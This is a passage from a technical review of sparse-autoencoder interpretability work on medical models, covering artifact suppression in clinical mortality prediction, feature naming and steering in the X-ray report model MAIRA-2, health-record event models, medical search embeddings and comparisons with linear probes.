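Mu and Chen used two medical models: ClinicalBERT, which accepts up to 512 tokens, and Clinical-Longformer, which accepts up to 4,096. They split longer notes into overlapping chunks, and the model learned how much weight to give each chunk. They trained SAEs on these models' own activations (the third set-up), mainly at layers 8 and 11.

### Deciding which features are artifacts

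For each live feature, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the ten passages that activated the feature most. Gemini described the concept, put it in one of seven categories (such as "clinical" or "formatting artifact"), and classified it as related or unrelated to 30-day mortality. It also proposed five formal medical terms. The researchers searched the ICD-10 list for these terms, and Gemini could assign only codes that appeared in the results.

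This restriction prevents invented codes, but a real code can still be wrong. ICD codes mostly describe medical problems, so a feature for walking independently received R26.89, a code for abnormal gait, and a feature for normal abdominal findings received R19.1, abnormal bowel sounds. For features that responded to formatting, Gemini was prompted to take search terms from the nearest medical context, so a feature for a separator could receive a diagnosis code. Between 48% and 58% of the features received at least one code, depending on the SAE.

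Wrong labels do more harm when researchers use them to choose which features to suppress, because the model then loses whatever information those features carried. The researchers therefore ran the labelling three times. They suppressed a feature only if it was labelled in all three runs as a formatting or de-identification artifact and as unrelated to mortality. De-identification artifacts are the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. Of the features labelled as artifacts in at least one run, only 44% to 51% passed this test. Those that passed included features for line breaks in medication lists, semicolons and the placeholder for a doctor's name.

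The three runs used the same model, prompt and ten passages. Their agreement shows that Gemini is consistent, but it could make the same mistake each time. It also seems to apply the mortality label too broadly, since it labeled 71% to 80% of all features as related to mortality. Gemini was given only the strongest activations, whereas CAST removes a feature at every strength, including any weak activations that are clinical.

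### Subtracting the artifacts

After labelling, CAST freezes the model's layers up to and including the one where the SAE sits. At that layer, it subtracts the artifact features from each token's activation, and it trains only the layers above and the final classifier. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of artifact features, the edited activation of token $t$ is

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} f_{t,j}\, d_j$$

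The frozen layers keep producing the activations the SAE was trained on, so the features cannot drift during fine-tuning. The subtraction also continues when the finished model makes predictions.

A simpler design, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus the artifacts, would also discard everything the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose an activation is (1.0, 0.8, 0.3), where the numbers stand for kidney failure, a line break and frailty, and the dictionary has no feature for frailty. The reconstruction is (1.0, 0.8, 0). Removing the line break from it gives (1.0, 0, 0), which loses the frailty signal. Subtracting the line break from the original activation gives (1.0, 0, 0.3), which keeps it.

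The drawback is that any part of the artifact the SAE misses also stays. If the line-break feature fires at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the model still receives a line-break signal of 0.2. With a TopK SAE, a feature outside the 64 strongest for a token has a strength of zero, so CAST doesn't subtract it. The trained layers may also be able to infer the template from the features that remain.

### Which features change the predicted risk

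To audit the finished model, Mu and Chen estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Let $s$ be the model's score for death before it becomes a probability (the log-odds). The attribution of feature $j$ is

$$A_j = \sum_t f_{t,j}\, \big\langle \nabla_t s,\; d_j \big\rangle$$

where $\nabla_t s$ describes how the score responds to small changes in token $t$'s activation. For example, if the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the feature's direction and the feature has a strength of 2 on one token, the attribution is 1.

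Calculating the effects exactly would require a separate run of the upper layers with each of the 8,192 features ablated, while the formula needs one forward and one backward pass for all of them. But the formula assumes that the score changes at a constant rate as a feature shrinks to zero. The researchers checked this on 30 test notes, comparing about 180 features in each. The rank correlation between the estimated and exact effects averaged 0.976. The estimated sizes were less accurate, with errors averaging about 38% of the average effect, so the attributions are better for ranking features than for measuring their effects.

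The table gives average attributions for ClinicalBERT with SAEs at layer 11 and, where the paper prints it, text that strongly activates each feature.

| Feature label | Average attribution | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| "Soft" abdomen | +0.21 | "abd : soft , nt , nd , normal" |
| Palliative care | +0.18 | "round of palliative chemo" |
| COPD exacerbation | +0.15 | "temp > 101.5, worsening pain" |
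| Metastatic disease | +0.04 | |
| Acute kidney failure | +0.02 | |
| Major surgery or invasive procedure | −0.12 | "major surgical or invasive procedure :" |
| Independent walking | −0.29 | "activity status : ambulatory - independent" |

An attribution of +0.18 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.2, and −0.29 multiplies them by about 0.75. Acute kidney failure raises the odds by only 2%.

The palliative care and independent walking features make clinical sense, and mobility features were among the strongest risk-lowering ones for all three types of SAE. Three other features may be artifacts that the labelling missed. The "COPD exacerbation" feature (a flare-up of chronic lung disease) fires on what looks like a standard instruction about when to call the doctor, and the appendix describes it as worsening or new symptoms in general. A soft abdomen is a normal finding, so there is no obvious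 reason for it to raise the risk of death. The main table of results omits this feature, even though its attribution is higher than that of palliative care. The surgery feature responds to a section heading.

A clinical feature can also be a shortcut. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of acute respiratory distress syndrome, found that even curated clinical variables can be shortcuts if they stand in for the label. Palliative care may be one, because a doctor who arranges it often already expects the patient to die. A prediction of death based on it could be accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

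Independent walking shows the opposite problem. The text that activates it looks like a fixed template line, but the entry on that line matters. One of the suppressed features responds to ticked boxes of the form "(x) yes no", and in the printed example the box records whether someone had considered certain services for the patient. Suppressing the format may also remove the answer. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artifacts can carry clinical or demographic information and call for experts to review the suppressed features.

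### Did suppression improve the predictions?

AUROC here measures how well the predicted risks rank patients who died above survivors. In the table, "text deletion" means removing the identified artifacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Text deletion | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
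| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

The largest gain, from 0.832 to 0.858, is hard to attribute to the SAE, because deleting the artifacts from the text did almost as well. But in the other three rows, text deletion did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't a dependable substitute. Three of the four CAST versions of Longformer in the table also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

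The ordinary models had the same frozen layers as the CAST models, which makes the comparison fair but may weaken the baseline. When the researchers froze ClinicalBERT only up to layer 4, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.842, which closes about a third of the gap with CAST. Longformer got worse with fewer frozen layers.

In the appendix, Mu and Chen tested these differences by resampling the test notes 10,000 times. The tests cover the eight CAST models in the table:

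- AUROC improved significantly in four of them.
- The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative when deaths are rare, improved significantly in none.
- F1 improved significantly in five when every model used a probability of 0.5 as its threshold for predicting death.
- F1 improved significantly in none when each model used the threshold that had worked best on the validation data.

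Many of the F1 gains therefore reflect where a model's probabilities lie relative to 0.5, and are weak evidence that it separates the patients better. For Longformer with the Matryoshka SAE at layer 11, the *p*-value for an improvement in AUROC was 0.998, which is strong evidence of a small decline. The tests also understate the uncertainty, because the researchers trained each model only once and resampling the test notes doesn't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

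The most consistent gain was in *calibration*, which is how well the predicted probabilities match the actual death rates. It improved significantly in seven of the eight models. But all the models greatly overestimate the risk, probably because the training loss gives each death about 27 times the weight of a survival. The best CAST model had a Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better) of 0.051, compared with 0.082 for its baseline. Giving every patient the same risk of 3.6% would score 0.035. Rescaling the probabilities on validation data, a standard remedy, might well improve calibration more than suppressing artifacts does.

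Absolute performance is also modest. The best F1 at the 0.5 threshold in the main results was 0.323. GPT-4, a 2023 model not trained on this task, scored about the same. Mu and Chen present CAST as a research framework, not a tool ready for clinical use.

### Whether the labels made the difference

Subtracting any set of features during training might help by making it harder for the model to overfit. To test this, the researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning of ClinicalBERT with two versions, one that subtracted artifact features at layer 11 and one that subtracted the same number of mortality-related features there. Subtracting artifact features improved F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, while subtracting mortality-related features made both worse.

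This is the best evidence that the labels matter. The comparison matches the number of features but not how often or how strongly they fire, so the two versions may have removed very different amounts of information. It also lacks a version with randomly chosen features. Since Gemini labeled nearly 80% of ClinicalBERT's features as mortality-related, a random set would consist mostly of those, and blocking the mortality-related features may do no more harm than blocking random ones.

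Higher accuracy at the same hospital doesn't show that CAST removes shortcuts. A shortcut that works throughout a hospital also works on that hospital's test set, so removing it should leave accuracy there unchanged or lower it. The benefit should appear at a hospital with different templates. If accuracy rises at the original hospital, a more likely explanation is that CAST kept the model from fitting coincidences among the roughly 1,300 deaths in its training set. That is useful too, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform at other hospitals.

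Mu and Chen also tested the trained models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, an older collection with different templates and record software. In each of the four combinations of model and layer, the best CAST version had a higher F1 and better calibration than the baseline. AUROC results were again mixed. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11, AUROC rose from 0.826 to 0.842 with the TopK SAE, but for Longformer at layer 8, all three CAST versions fell below the baseline of 0.850. This is a weak test of transfer because both collections come from the same Boston hospital and the SAEs had already been trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III notes. Mu and Chen say that it is not a test of distribution shift. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, which covers text cleaning, also leaves for future work whether training on cleaned notes helps a model at other sites.

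No clinician checked the feature labels, either. The attributions would make such a review practical, because clinicians could start with the few hundred features that affect predictions most. Judging by the table above, they would find mistakes among the first ten labels.

### Penalising the classifier as well

Before CAST, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues used SAE features to remove unwanted concepts while fine-tuning general language models, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). Mu and Chen describe the aim as stopping a model from picking up unintended generalisations such as gender bias. CAST applies a similar idea to clinical notes, where the unwanted concepts are harder to define. A researcher can say in advance that gender should not affect a certain answer, but whether a ticked box is an artifact depends on what the box was for.

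Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that studied PLM-ICD, argue in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification* that subtracting a feature is not enough. A classifier can recover the deleted feature from correlated features, just as the name "Alice" still gives away an applicant's gender after an employer deletes gender from the job application.

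Their method, Self-Regul, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a linear classifier with weights $w$ on its activations. It subtracts the unwanted features, as CAST does, and adds a penalty to the classifier's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(y,\; \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h)\big) + \beta \sum_{j \in \mathcal{A}} |w \cdot d_j|$$

CE is the ordinary prediction error and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $w$ is (2, 1) and the line-break direction is (0, 1). A line-break signal of 0.8 that remains after the subtraction then raises the score by 0.8. The penalty pushes $w$ towards (2, 0), where the remaining signal does not change the score.

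A more direct approach would penalise the correlation between each unwanted feature and the predictions, but this needs a good estimate of the feature's average strength. Wu and colleagues calculate that for a feature active in 1% of texts, estimating its average strength when active to within a tenth of a standard deviation takes

$$n = \frac{1}{0.01}\left(\frac{1.96}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 38{,}400$$

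texts. Their medical dataset has 529. The penalty on $w$ avoids the problem because it depends only on the weights and the feature directions.

The tests of Self-Regul used activations from Mistral-7B. The medical task was to tell pneumonia from upper respiratory infections in conversations between doctors and patients. Self-Regul's F1 was 68.2%, against 65.2% for the best alternative, but it had a standard deviation of 6.1 points between runs, so the gain could be chance. The gain in detecting toxic chat messages was much clearer, with an F1 of 50.4% against 44.8% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

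Subtraction without the penalty scored 40.8% on toxic chat, compared with 41.0% for a classifier with no feature removal. On the medical task, the scores were 64.1% and 63.2%, respectively, a difference well within the noise. This raises a concern about CAST, which relies on subtraction alone and then trains whole layers that could learn to recover the artifacts. Training a small classifier to recognise the template from CAST's edited activations would be a direct check, but Mu and Chen don't report one.

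Mu and Chen compared CAST with Self-Regul on the mortality task, and Self-Regul had a lower AUROC in seven of the eight settings. For ClinicalBERT at layer 11 with the TopK SAE, Self-Regul reached 0.835, between ordinary fine-tuning and CAST. They also tested a classifier trained on frozen SAE features, adapted from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in every setting. Unlike these two methods, CAST could train the upper layers, so the comparison doesn't show which way of using the features is better. Self-Regul was also at a disadvantage because Mu and Chen applied it to an average over all the tokens in a note, although their SAEs had learned from single tokens. An average over thousands of tokens mixes far more concepts than a single token, and the SAE may not separate them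 well enough to identify the artifacts.

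## Features in radiology, health-record and medical search models

Researchers have trained SAEs on coding models, and also on medical models that write whole reports, predict the next event in a patient's record or search a library of articles. They have tested what the features mean in different ways.

### A model that writes X-ray reports

MAIRA-2 is a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of a chest X-ray report. It combines an image encoder specialised in radiology with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Microsoft made the language model by fine-tuning Vicuna, a general chat model, on about 511,000 examples from 226,000 patients. Besides the current X-ray, MAIRA-2 can use a side view, the reason for the examination, and the patient's previous X-ray and report.

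Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, trained a Matryoshka SAE on the tuned model itself. They used residual stream activations at layer 15 of 32, taken from 158,555 examples in MIMIC-CXR, the X-ray collection of the same Boston hospital. The SAE has 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token.

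One X-ray takes up 1,369 tokens, but the researchers kept only the last one, along with the text that varies between patients. This left 34.7 million tokens, or about 219 per example, at most three of them from images. The dictionary therefore mostly describes how MAIRA-2 represents text, including the finished findings sections that the researchers gave the model as input. A feature for a collapsed lung may fire because the report has already mentioned one, so its firing doesn't show that the model detected a collapsed lung in the X-ray.

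The researchers also found that they had accidentally reversed the sizes of the Matryoshka groups. The first group, which has to reconstruct the activation without the others, held half of the features instead of a sixteenth, so training pushed it less toward broad concepts. They think this made the features slightly less interpretable.

### How many features could be named

GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples, then evaluated the name on 200 others using the detection test. The activating examples were drawn from each feature's strongest activations. Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and about 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5.

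A judge that answers "yes" to every example in a balanced test has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67, so the 0.5 that Bouzid and colleagues treat as chance is too low. Vague names make "yes" answers more likely, and recall was indeed consistently higher than precision. For instance, a feature that fires on 87% of tokens was named "Detailed comparison with prior images highlighting interval changes" and scored 0.67. Many names that scored between 0.5 and 0.67 may be no more informative than those below 0.5.

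The 1.8% isn't directly comparable with success rates in studies that score only a selection of features, because GPT-4o scored 99.5% of the dictionary, including features that other studies tend to skip. GPT-4o also received only text, with a placeholder for each image, so it was unlikely to identify features for visible details that no report mentions.

The best features are often more specific than the 14 standard CheXpert labels. The table shows a selection, with the number of tokens on which each feature fired in a sample of 500,000. (Some scores differ slightly between the paper's main text and its appendix. These are from the appendix.)

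| Feature name, shortened | F1 | Active tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raised half of the diaphragm | 0.97 | 159 |
| Surgical clips | 0.96 | 416 |
| Signs of chronic obstructive lung disease | 0.94 | 258 |
| Unfolded or winding aorta | 0.93 | 322 |
| Scoliosis | 0.90 | 486 |
| The word "however" before a possible problem | 0.88 | 660 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.86 | 4,444 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.84 | 5,922 |

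The feature names also overlap. Among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85, the researchers found seven apparent repetitions, such as two features for a raised diaphragm. About 30 of the 74 features they list concern tubes, catheters and other devices, and several of these have nearly the same name. A balanced test also inflates the scores of rare features most, such as a diaphragm feature that fires on only 0.03% of tokens.

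### Steering the reports

To steer MAIRA-2, the researchers added ten times a feature's direction to the activation of every token in the prompt and in the report as the model wrote it. The activations had an average length of about 22, so if the directions have length 1, as in most SAEs, the edit was nearly half as long as a typical activation. This intervention was much blunter than the one on MedGemma's phrasing feature, which only removed an existing difference.

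They steered 67 features on 7,906 X-ray studies. GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and scored two things: changes to the intended concept (on-target) and changes to anything else (off-target). These five examples come from the paper:

| Feature added | Original report | Steered report |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with earlier images | Lung volumes lower than before | Lung volumes low; no comparison |
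| Pleural effusion | No effusion; possible infection | Small effusion; possible partial lung collapse or infection |
| Clear lungs | New opacity, possibly pneumonia | Clear lungs |
| Scoliosis | Normal heart and lungs | Signs of sarcoidosis, wires from chest surgery, no scoliosis |
| Findings reported by telephone | Effusion on the right | Effusions on both sides, air around the right lung, no telephone call |

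Steering changed nothing in about 35% of cases and generally caused more off-target than on-target changes. The clear-lungs feature had the highest rate of purely on-target changes, at 11.3% of reports. Steering with the pleural effusion feature caused both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports. Adding features for scoliosis or rib fractures caused off-target changes in more than half of the reports and almost no on-target ones. The researchers had looked for features that would steer well, so randomly chosen features would probably do worse.

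A steered report can score well on these measures and still be a bad report. GPT-4o gave the clear-lungs example full marks because only the intended concept changed, but the steered report no longer mentions a possible pneumonia, even though the X-ray was the same.

Bouzid and colleagues found no strong association between the detection score, which measures how accurate a feature's name is, and steering success, so a feature with an accurate name can still give little control over what the model writes. Features that fired more often steered somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.40 across 50 features), and those that worked when added also tended to work when subtracted (0.90 across 67 features).

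The researchers didn't add random directions of the same length as a control, so it's unclear how many of the off-target changes any edit of that size would cause. On-target success is also hard to measure when a report already contains the concept. If the original report describes fluid around both lungs, adding the effusion feature should change nothing, but the judge counts this as no effect.

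### Models of record events

Some medical models don't process text. FlatASCEND is a small transformer with 14.5 million parameters, trained to predict the next event in a patient's record. Each token is a coded event, such as a metformin prescription or a troponin result in the highest fifth (troponin leaks from damaged heart muscle). Because FlatASCEND was trained only on records and not fine-tuned from a text model, its features don't show how medical fine-tuning changes a text model.

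Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features at ten points in the model, keeping 16 features active per token. On INSPECT, a set of records from 19,000 outpatients, features became broader with depth:

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
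| Average token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |

Layer 0 is the model's input, where an activation encodes little more than which event occurred. The vocabulary has only 220 token types, so an SAE with 3,072 features can work there almost as a lookup table. Features at layer 6 must combine events to some extent, but a feature that fires on 30 kinds of event could represent either a clinical pattern or an unrelated mix. In experiments by Heap and colleagues, a control network also had features that fired on many different tokens, and the names given to those features were meaningless.

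Sainsbury and colleagues report that 92.2% of the layer-6 features draw more than half of their activations from one category, such as laboratory results, drugs or diagnoses. They present this as evidence that the features are coherent, but the categories are very broad. A feature that fired equally on high potassium, normal cholesterol and low haemoglobin would meet the threshold, because all three are laboratory results. If most events in a record were laboratory results, a feature that fired at random would meet it too, and the study gives no baseline for random firing. The researchers call category-level coherence a weaker property than monosemanticity.

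Individual features look more convincing. One fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which together suggest a patient sedated on a ventilator. Another, which fires on high troponin, a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement, was the best single predictor of death. But the researchers chose their examples from features concentrated in one category. Also, only 21% of layer-6 features reappeared across three training seeds, compared with 42% at layer 0, where features mostly track single events.

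The causal test used warfarin, a drug that slows clotting and raises the INR, a blood-test measure of clotting time. FlatASCEND's simulated records partly reproduce this link. The researchers edited features for high INR results, expecting the link to weaken, and compared the effect with that of editing 10 to 20 random sets of features. For a full ablation, their "delta-mode" edit is the same subtraction that Wu and colleagues had used on the medical coding model, although the researchers describe it as a new method. It reduced the noise about 86-fold compared with replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction.

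None of the four experiments produced an effect clearly outside the range for random sets of features. The strongest edit lowered the measure of the warfarin effect by 0.140, from an initial value of only 0.052. Editing random sets lowered it by 0.055 on average, which was also enough to remove the effect, so an edit this strong doesn't isolate the features responsible for the link.

In the same study, SAE features predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.997 when the input was the whole hospital stay, compared with 0.975 for the original activations. But the last events of a stay, such as orders for comfort care, can reveal the outcome. With only the first 48 hours as input, the AUROC was 0.836 for the SAE features, 0.914 for the original activations and 0.864 for simple event counts.

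### Syndromes and patterns in time

A feature that combines many events may correspond to a *syndrome*, a group of signs that tend to occur together. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, looked for syndromes in a model trained on event sequences from MIMIC-IV, a dataset of electronic health records (EHRs). It found features that may match known syndromes and traced how they are built from simpler features in earlier layers. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, and found that changing the simpler features had measurable effects downstream.

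The same study found that the features are organised differently from the ICD, partly by prevalence. This is plausible because the ICD serves record-keeping and billing as well as medicine, while the model only has to predict events, and diagnoses in distant ICD chapters can lead to similar events for a patient. The features also aligned with held-out groups of ICD codes, which is consistent with the finding because a feature can track a diagnosis without grouping it with others as the ICD does. The unfamiliar organisation isn't necessarily a medical discovery, since it may reflect which tests one hospital orders together or how one SAE happened to divide the space.

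Ordinary SAEs treat each token separately, whereas clinical patterns unfold over hours. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built this into the design. Each of their 1,280 features has a short list of variables, such as blood pressure and lactate, and up to four bell-shaped time windows in which it can be active. For a window centred at time $\mu$ with width $\sigma$, the weight at time $t$ is

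$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on five kinds of model for intensive-care records. Four clinicians judged the resulting concepts plausible, with average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40.

These ratings are encouraging, but the features are coherent partly by design. A training penalty encourages each feature to use variables from a single organ system, such as the kidneys or the heart. Clinicians would find such features easier to recognise, even if the model itself mixes the systems. Yeo and colleagues also tested their explanations by removing events from the patient's record and measuring the change in the prediction. This tests whether the highlighted events matter, but it is weaker evidence about the features than editing the features directly would be.

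### Do feature names hold in other texts?

A medical search engine turns each question and each passage in its library into a single vector, called an *embedding*, and ranks the passages by how closely their embeddings match the question's. The features of an SAE trained on embeddings describe a whole text rather than individual tokens.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did this at the French health company Doctolib. They used three embedding models: BGE, a general model; MedEmbed, a version of BGE fine-tuned on clinical data; and Google's Gemini embedding model. The SAEs learned from CURE, a collection of clinical questions and passages from biomedical articles. Besides reconstructing the embeddings, each SAE had to keep a question's code close to the code of a relevant passage. The added loss for question $q$ with relevant passage $p$ is

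$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{q,p}/\tau)}{\sum_{c} \exp(s_{q,c}/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between two sparse codes, $\tau$ sets how strongly differences count, and the sum runs over the relevant passage and a batch of others. With $\tau = 0.1$, a relevant passage at 0.8 and one irrelevant passage at 0.6, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Raising the first similarity or lowering the second reduces the loss.

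The extra training on CURE improved search on that collection. With 64 active features, the BGE codes scored 57.1 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, against 53.1 for the original embeddings. On the other five collections, the codes did worse than the original embeddings. Some of the features' content therefore comes from the extra training rather than from what BGE already represented.

To test whether the features' names would apply to other collections, the researchers had MedGemma 4B name the features using CURE alone. MedGemma then estimated from each name whether the feature would fire on texts from all six collections. For the BGE features, the table shows the average correlation between these estimates and whether the features actually fired, along with the correlation when a simple list of characteristic words replaced the written name.

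| Text collection | Written name | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| CURE (used to make the names) | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD (medical articles) | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Bioinformatics | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Medical sciences | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition) | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Biology | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The feature names partly carried over to collections other than CURE, but lost between a quarter and a half of their predictive value. They were only moderately predictive on CURE itself, where the researchers had excluded the articles used to create them. The word lists did almost as well as the written names, which suggests that many features track a topic's vocabulary. SAE features still did better than the raw embedding values on every collection.

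Five clinicians did much better on a small version of the test, and their averaged answers were correct for 27 of 30 passages. The 30 features came from the top 60 of 3,072 in the automated test. The result confirms that the best names make sense to clinicians, but it provides little evidence about a typical feature.

The sparse codes have an advantage that the other models in this section lack. The search score is a sum of one product per feature:

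$$s_{q,c} = \sum_i \hat f_{q,i}\, \hat f_{c,i}$$

where the hats mean that each code has been scaled to length 1. One can therefore read off exactly how much each feature contributed, with no need for ablation. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", the four features that best separate a relevant passage, ranked first, from an irrelevant one, ranked sixth, contribute as follows:

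| Feature name | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 0.299 | 0.184 |
| Kidney stones | 0.244 | 0.171 |
| Kidney disease | 0.020 | 0.069 |
| Pandemic impact | 0.031 | 0 |
| Total | 0.594 | 0.424 |

The feature names may be inaccurate, even though the arithmetic is exact. Neither the question nor the quoted part of the relevant passage mentions a pandemic, so the feature named "pandemic impact" probably responds to impact more generally. The explanation is also exact only for this sparse search engine, and doesn't establish how the original BGE embeddings rank passages.

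The method is more useful when a search goes wrong. For a question about laboratory monitoring in newborns taking retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), the engine ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage with the answer twenty-third. The acne passage scored higher on "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", but did not score on "infant health". A developer can see from this that the engine gave too little weight to the patient's age.

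### Testing features at other hospitals

Researchers can also test whether a feature predicts what later happens to patients. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients. The report embeddings came from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general text model. After a strict correction for more than 600,000 comparisons, 397 of the 4,285 features were associated with at least one of 141 diagnoses made one to four years after the scan.

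The researchers then applied the same SAEs to held-out patients and to two other sites. About 69% of the 4,463 associations replicated in the held-out patients, 74% at the first outside site, and 55% at the second, where they tested only reports and scans. For example, a report feature for cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and varices predicted liver cancer in every cohort, as doctors would expect.

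These are stronger tests of transfer than another set of notes from the same Boston hospital. They show that the features carry information about patients, and they don't depend on a language model's assessment of the features' names. But an association with a later diagnosis can't confirm that a feature's name is right. The cirrhosis feature was associated with 39 of the 141 outcomes, including kidney and lung conditions. This fits the wide effects of cirrhosis, but a feature for severe illness in general could produce a similar pattern. Holland and colleagues also warn that diagnosis codes reflect hospital practices as well as patients' health.

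### Does medical training give cleaner features?

In the CT and MRI study by Wesp and colleagues, the general model DINOv3 had the highest monosemanticity score (0.71, against 0.39 for the medically trained BiomedParse and 0.20 for its untrained copy). They suggest that rich representations matter more than a match with the medical domain.

How they calculated the score limits what it can show. For each feature, they took the ten images that activate it most and multiplied two numbers:

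$$M = C \times \left(1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}\right)$$

$C$ is the average overlap between the sets of organs in each pair of images. $H(p)$ is the entropy of the organ counts, which is low when a few organs dominate, and $K$ is 121, the number of organ labels. If all ten images show the same single organ, the score is 1. If all ten show the same 12 organs, $C$ is still 1, but the score falls to 0.48. A feature that perfectly identifies one level of the abdomen would therefore score lower than one that identifies an isolated organ.

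The test also covers only normal anatomy, so a feature for a type of tumour, where medical training might help most, would have no label to match. The score for each SAE averages only its ten best features. By a count of features whose top images agreed better than chance, the medical model, BiomedParse, was slightly ahead of DINOv3, with 2,610 to 2,361 at the deepest level of the SAEs chosen for closer study.

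Comparing BiomedParse with DINOv3 can't isolate the effect of medical data, because BiomedParse is not a fine-tuned version of DINOv3 and the two differ in design and training as well as in the kind of images they learned from. The comparison does show that medical training doesn't guarantee cleaner features.

BGE and MedEmbed allow a fairer comparison, because MedEmbed is a tuned version of BGE. Bouchacourt and Brison drew similar conclusions for both models about how well the features' names fit, and MedEmbed was slightly worse at searching CURE, both before and after SAE training. These results give little evidence that medical tuning helped, though the extra search training could have hidden a difference. For MAIRA-2, nobody has reported an SAE trained the same way on Vicuna, so it's impossible to tell which of its X-ray concepts came from the radiology tuning.

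The table compares the main studies in this section. Only MAIRA-2 and MedEmbed are text models fine-tuned on medical data.

| Study | Model and training | SAE | Test of meaning | Causal test | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | MAIRA-2: general chat model tuned to write X-ray reports | Matryoshka, 16,384 features | GPT-4o detects activations from names | Steering 67 features; mostly off-target changes | None reported |
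| Sainsbury and colleagues | FlatASCEND: trained on record events | TopK, 3,072 features | Share of activations in one category | Editing INR features; no clear difference from random | None reported |
| *Probing Clinical Concepts* | Transformer trained on record events | SAEs linked across layers | Names from a language model; match with ICD groups | Activation patching; measurable effects | None mentioned in the abstract |
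| Yeo and colleagues | Five models trained on intensive-care records | Features with time windows, 1,280 | Clinical plausibility | Removing events from the input, not features | Four clinicians |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | BGE and Gemini (general), MedEmbed (BGE tuned on clinical data) | TopK with a search loss; 3,072 features for BGE | Names tested on five other collections | None needed for the sparse search score | Five clinicians, 30 of the best features |
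| Wesp and colleagues | DINOv3 (general images), BiomedParse (medical images) | Matryoshka, up to 8,192 features | Agreement of organ labels; MedGemma matches names to images | None | None |

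## Sparse features compared with simpler methods

In the FlatASCEND study, simple counts of the events in a patient's first 48 hours predicted death better than SAE features. Training an SAE takes millions of tokens and a lot of computation, so the SAE should offer something simpler methods don't. It might detect a clinical concept more accurately, control the model more precisely, or reveal a concept nobody had thought to look for.

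### The cheaper tools

Suppose a researcher wants to detect acute kidney failure and has a few hundred passages, each labelled as describing the condition or not. None of these methods needs an SAE:

- A *linear probe* is a logistic regression on the model's activations. It learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 otherwise.
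- A *difference-of-means direction* is the average activation on passages with the concept minus the average on passages without it. The dot product with this direction gives a score for the concept, and adding the direction to an activation steers the model.
- *Prompting* means asking the model whether a passage describes kidney failure, or telling it to write about kidney failure. It needs no labels.
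- A *word-count classifier* (or bag of words) ignores the model altogether. It is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in the passage.

A direction that is good for detecting a concept can be bad for steering. Suppose kidney failure adds (1, 0) to an activation, while the style of the note adds varying amounts of (1, 1). If style is unrelated to the disease, it averages out, and the difference between the mean activations with and without kidney failure is (1, 0). A probe can detect kidney failure better by learning the weights (1, −1), which give a score of 1 for kidney failure and 0 for any amount of style. But adding (1, −1) to an activation would also lower its second number, which kidney failure doesn't change.

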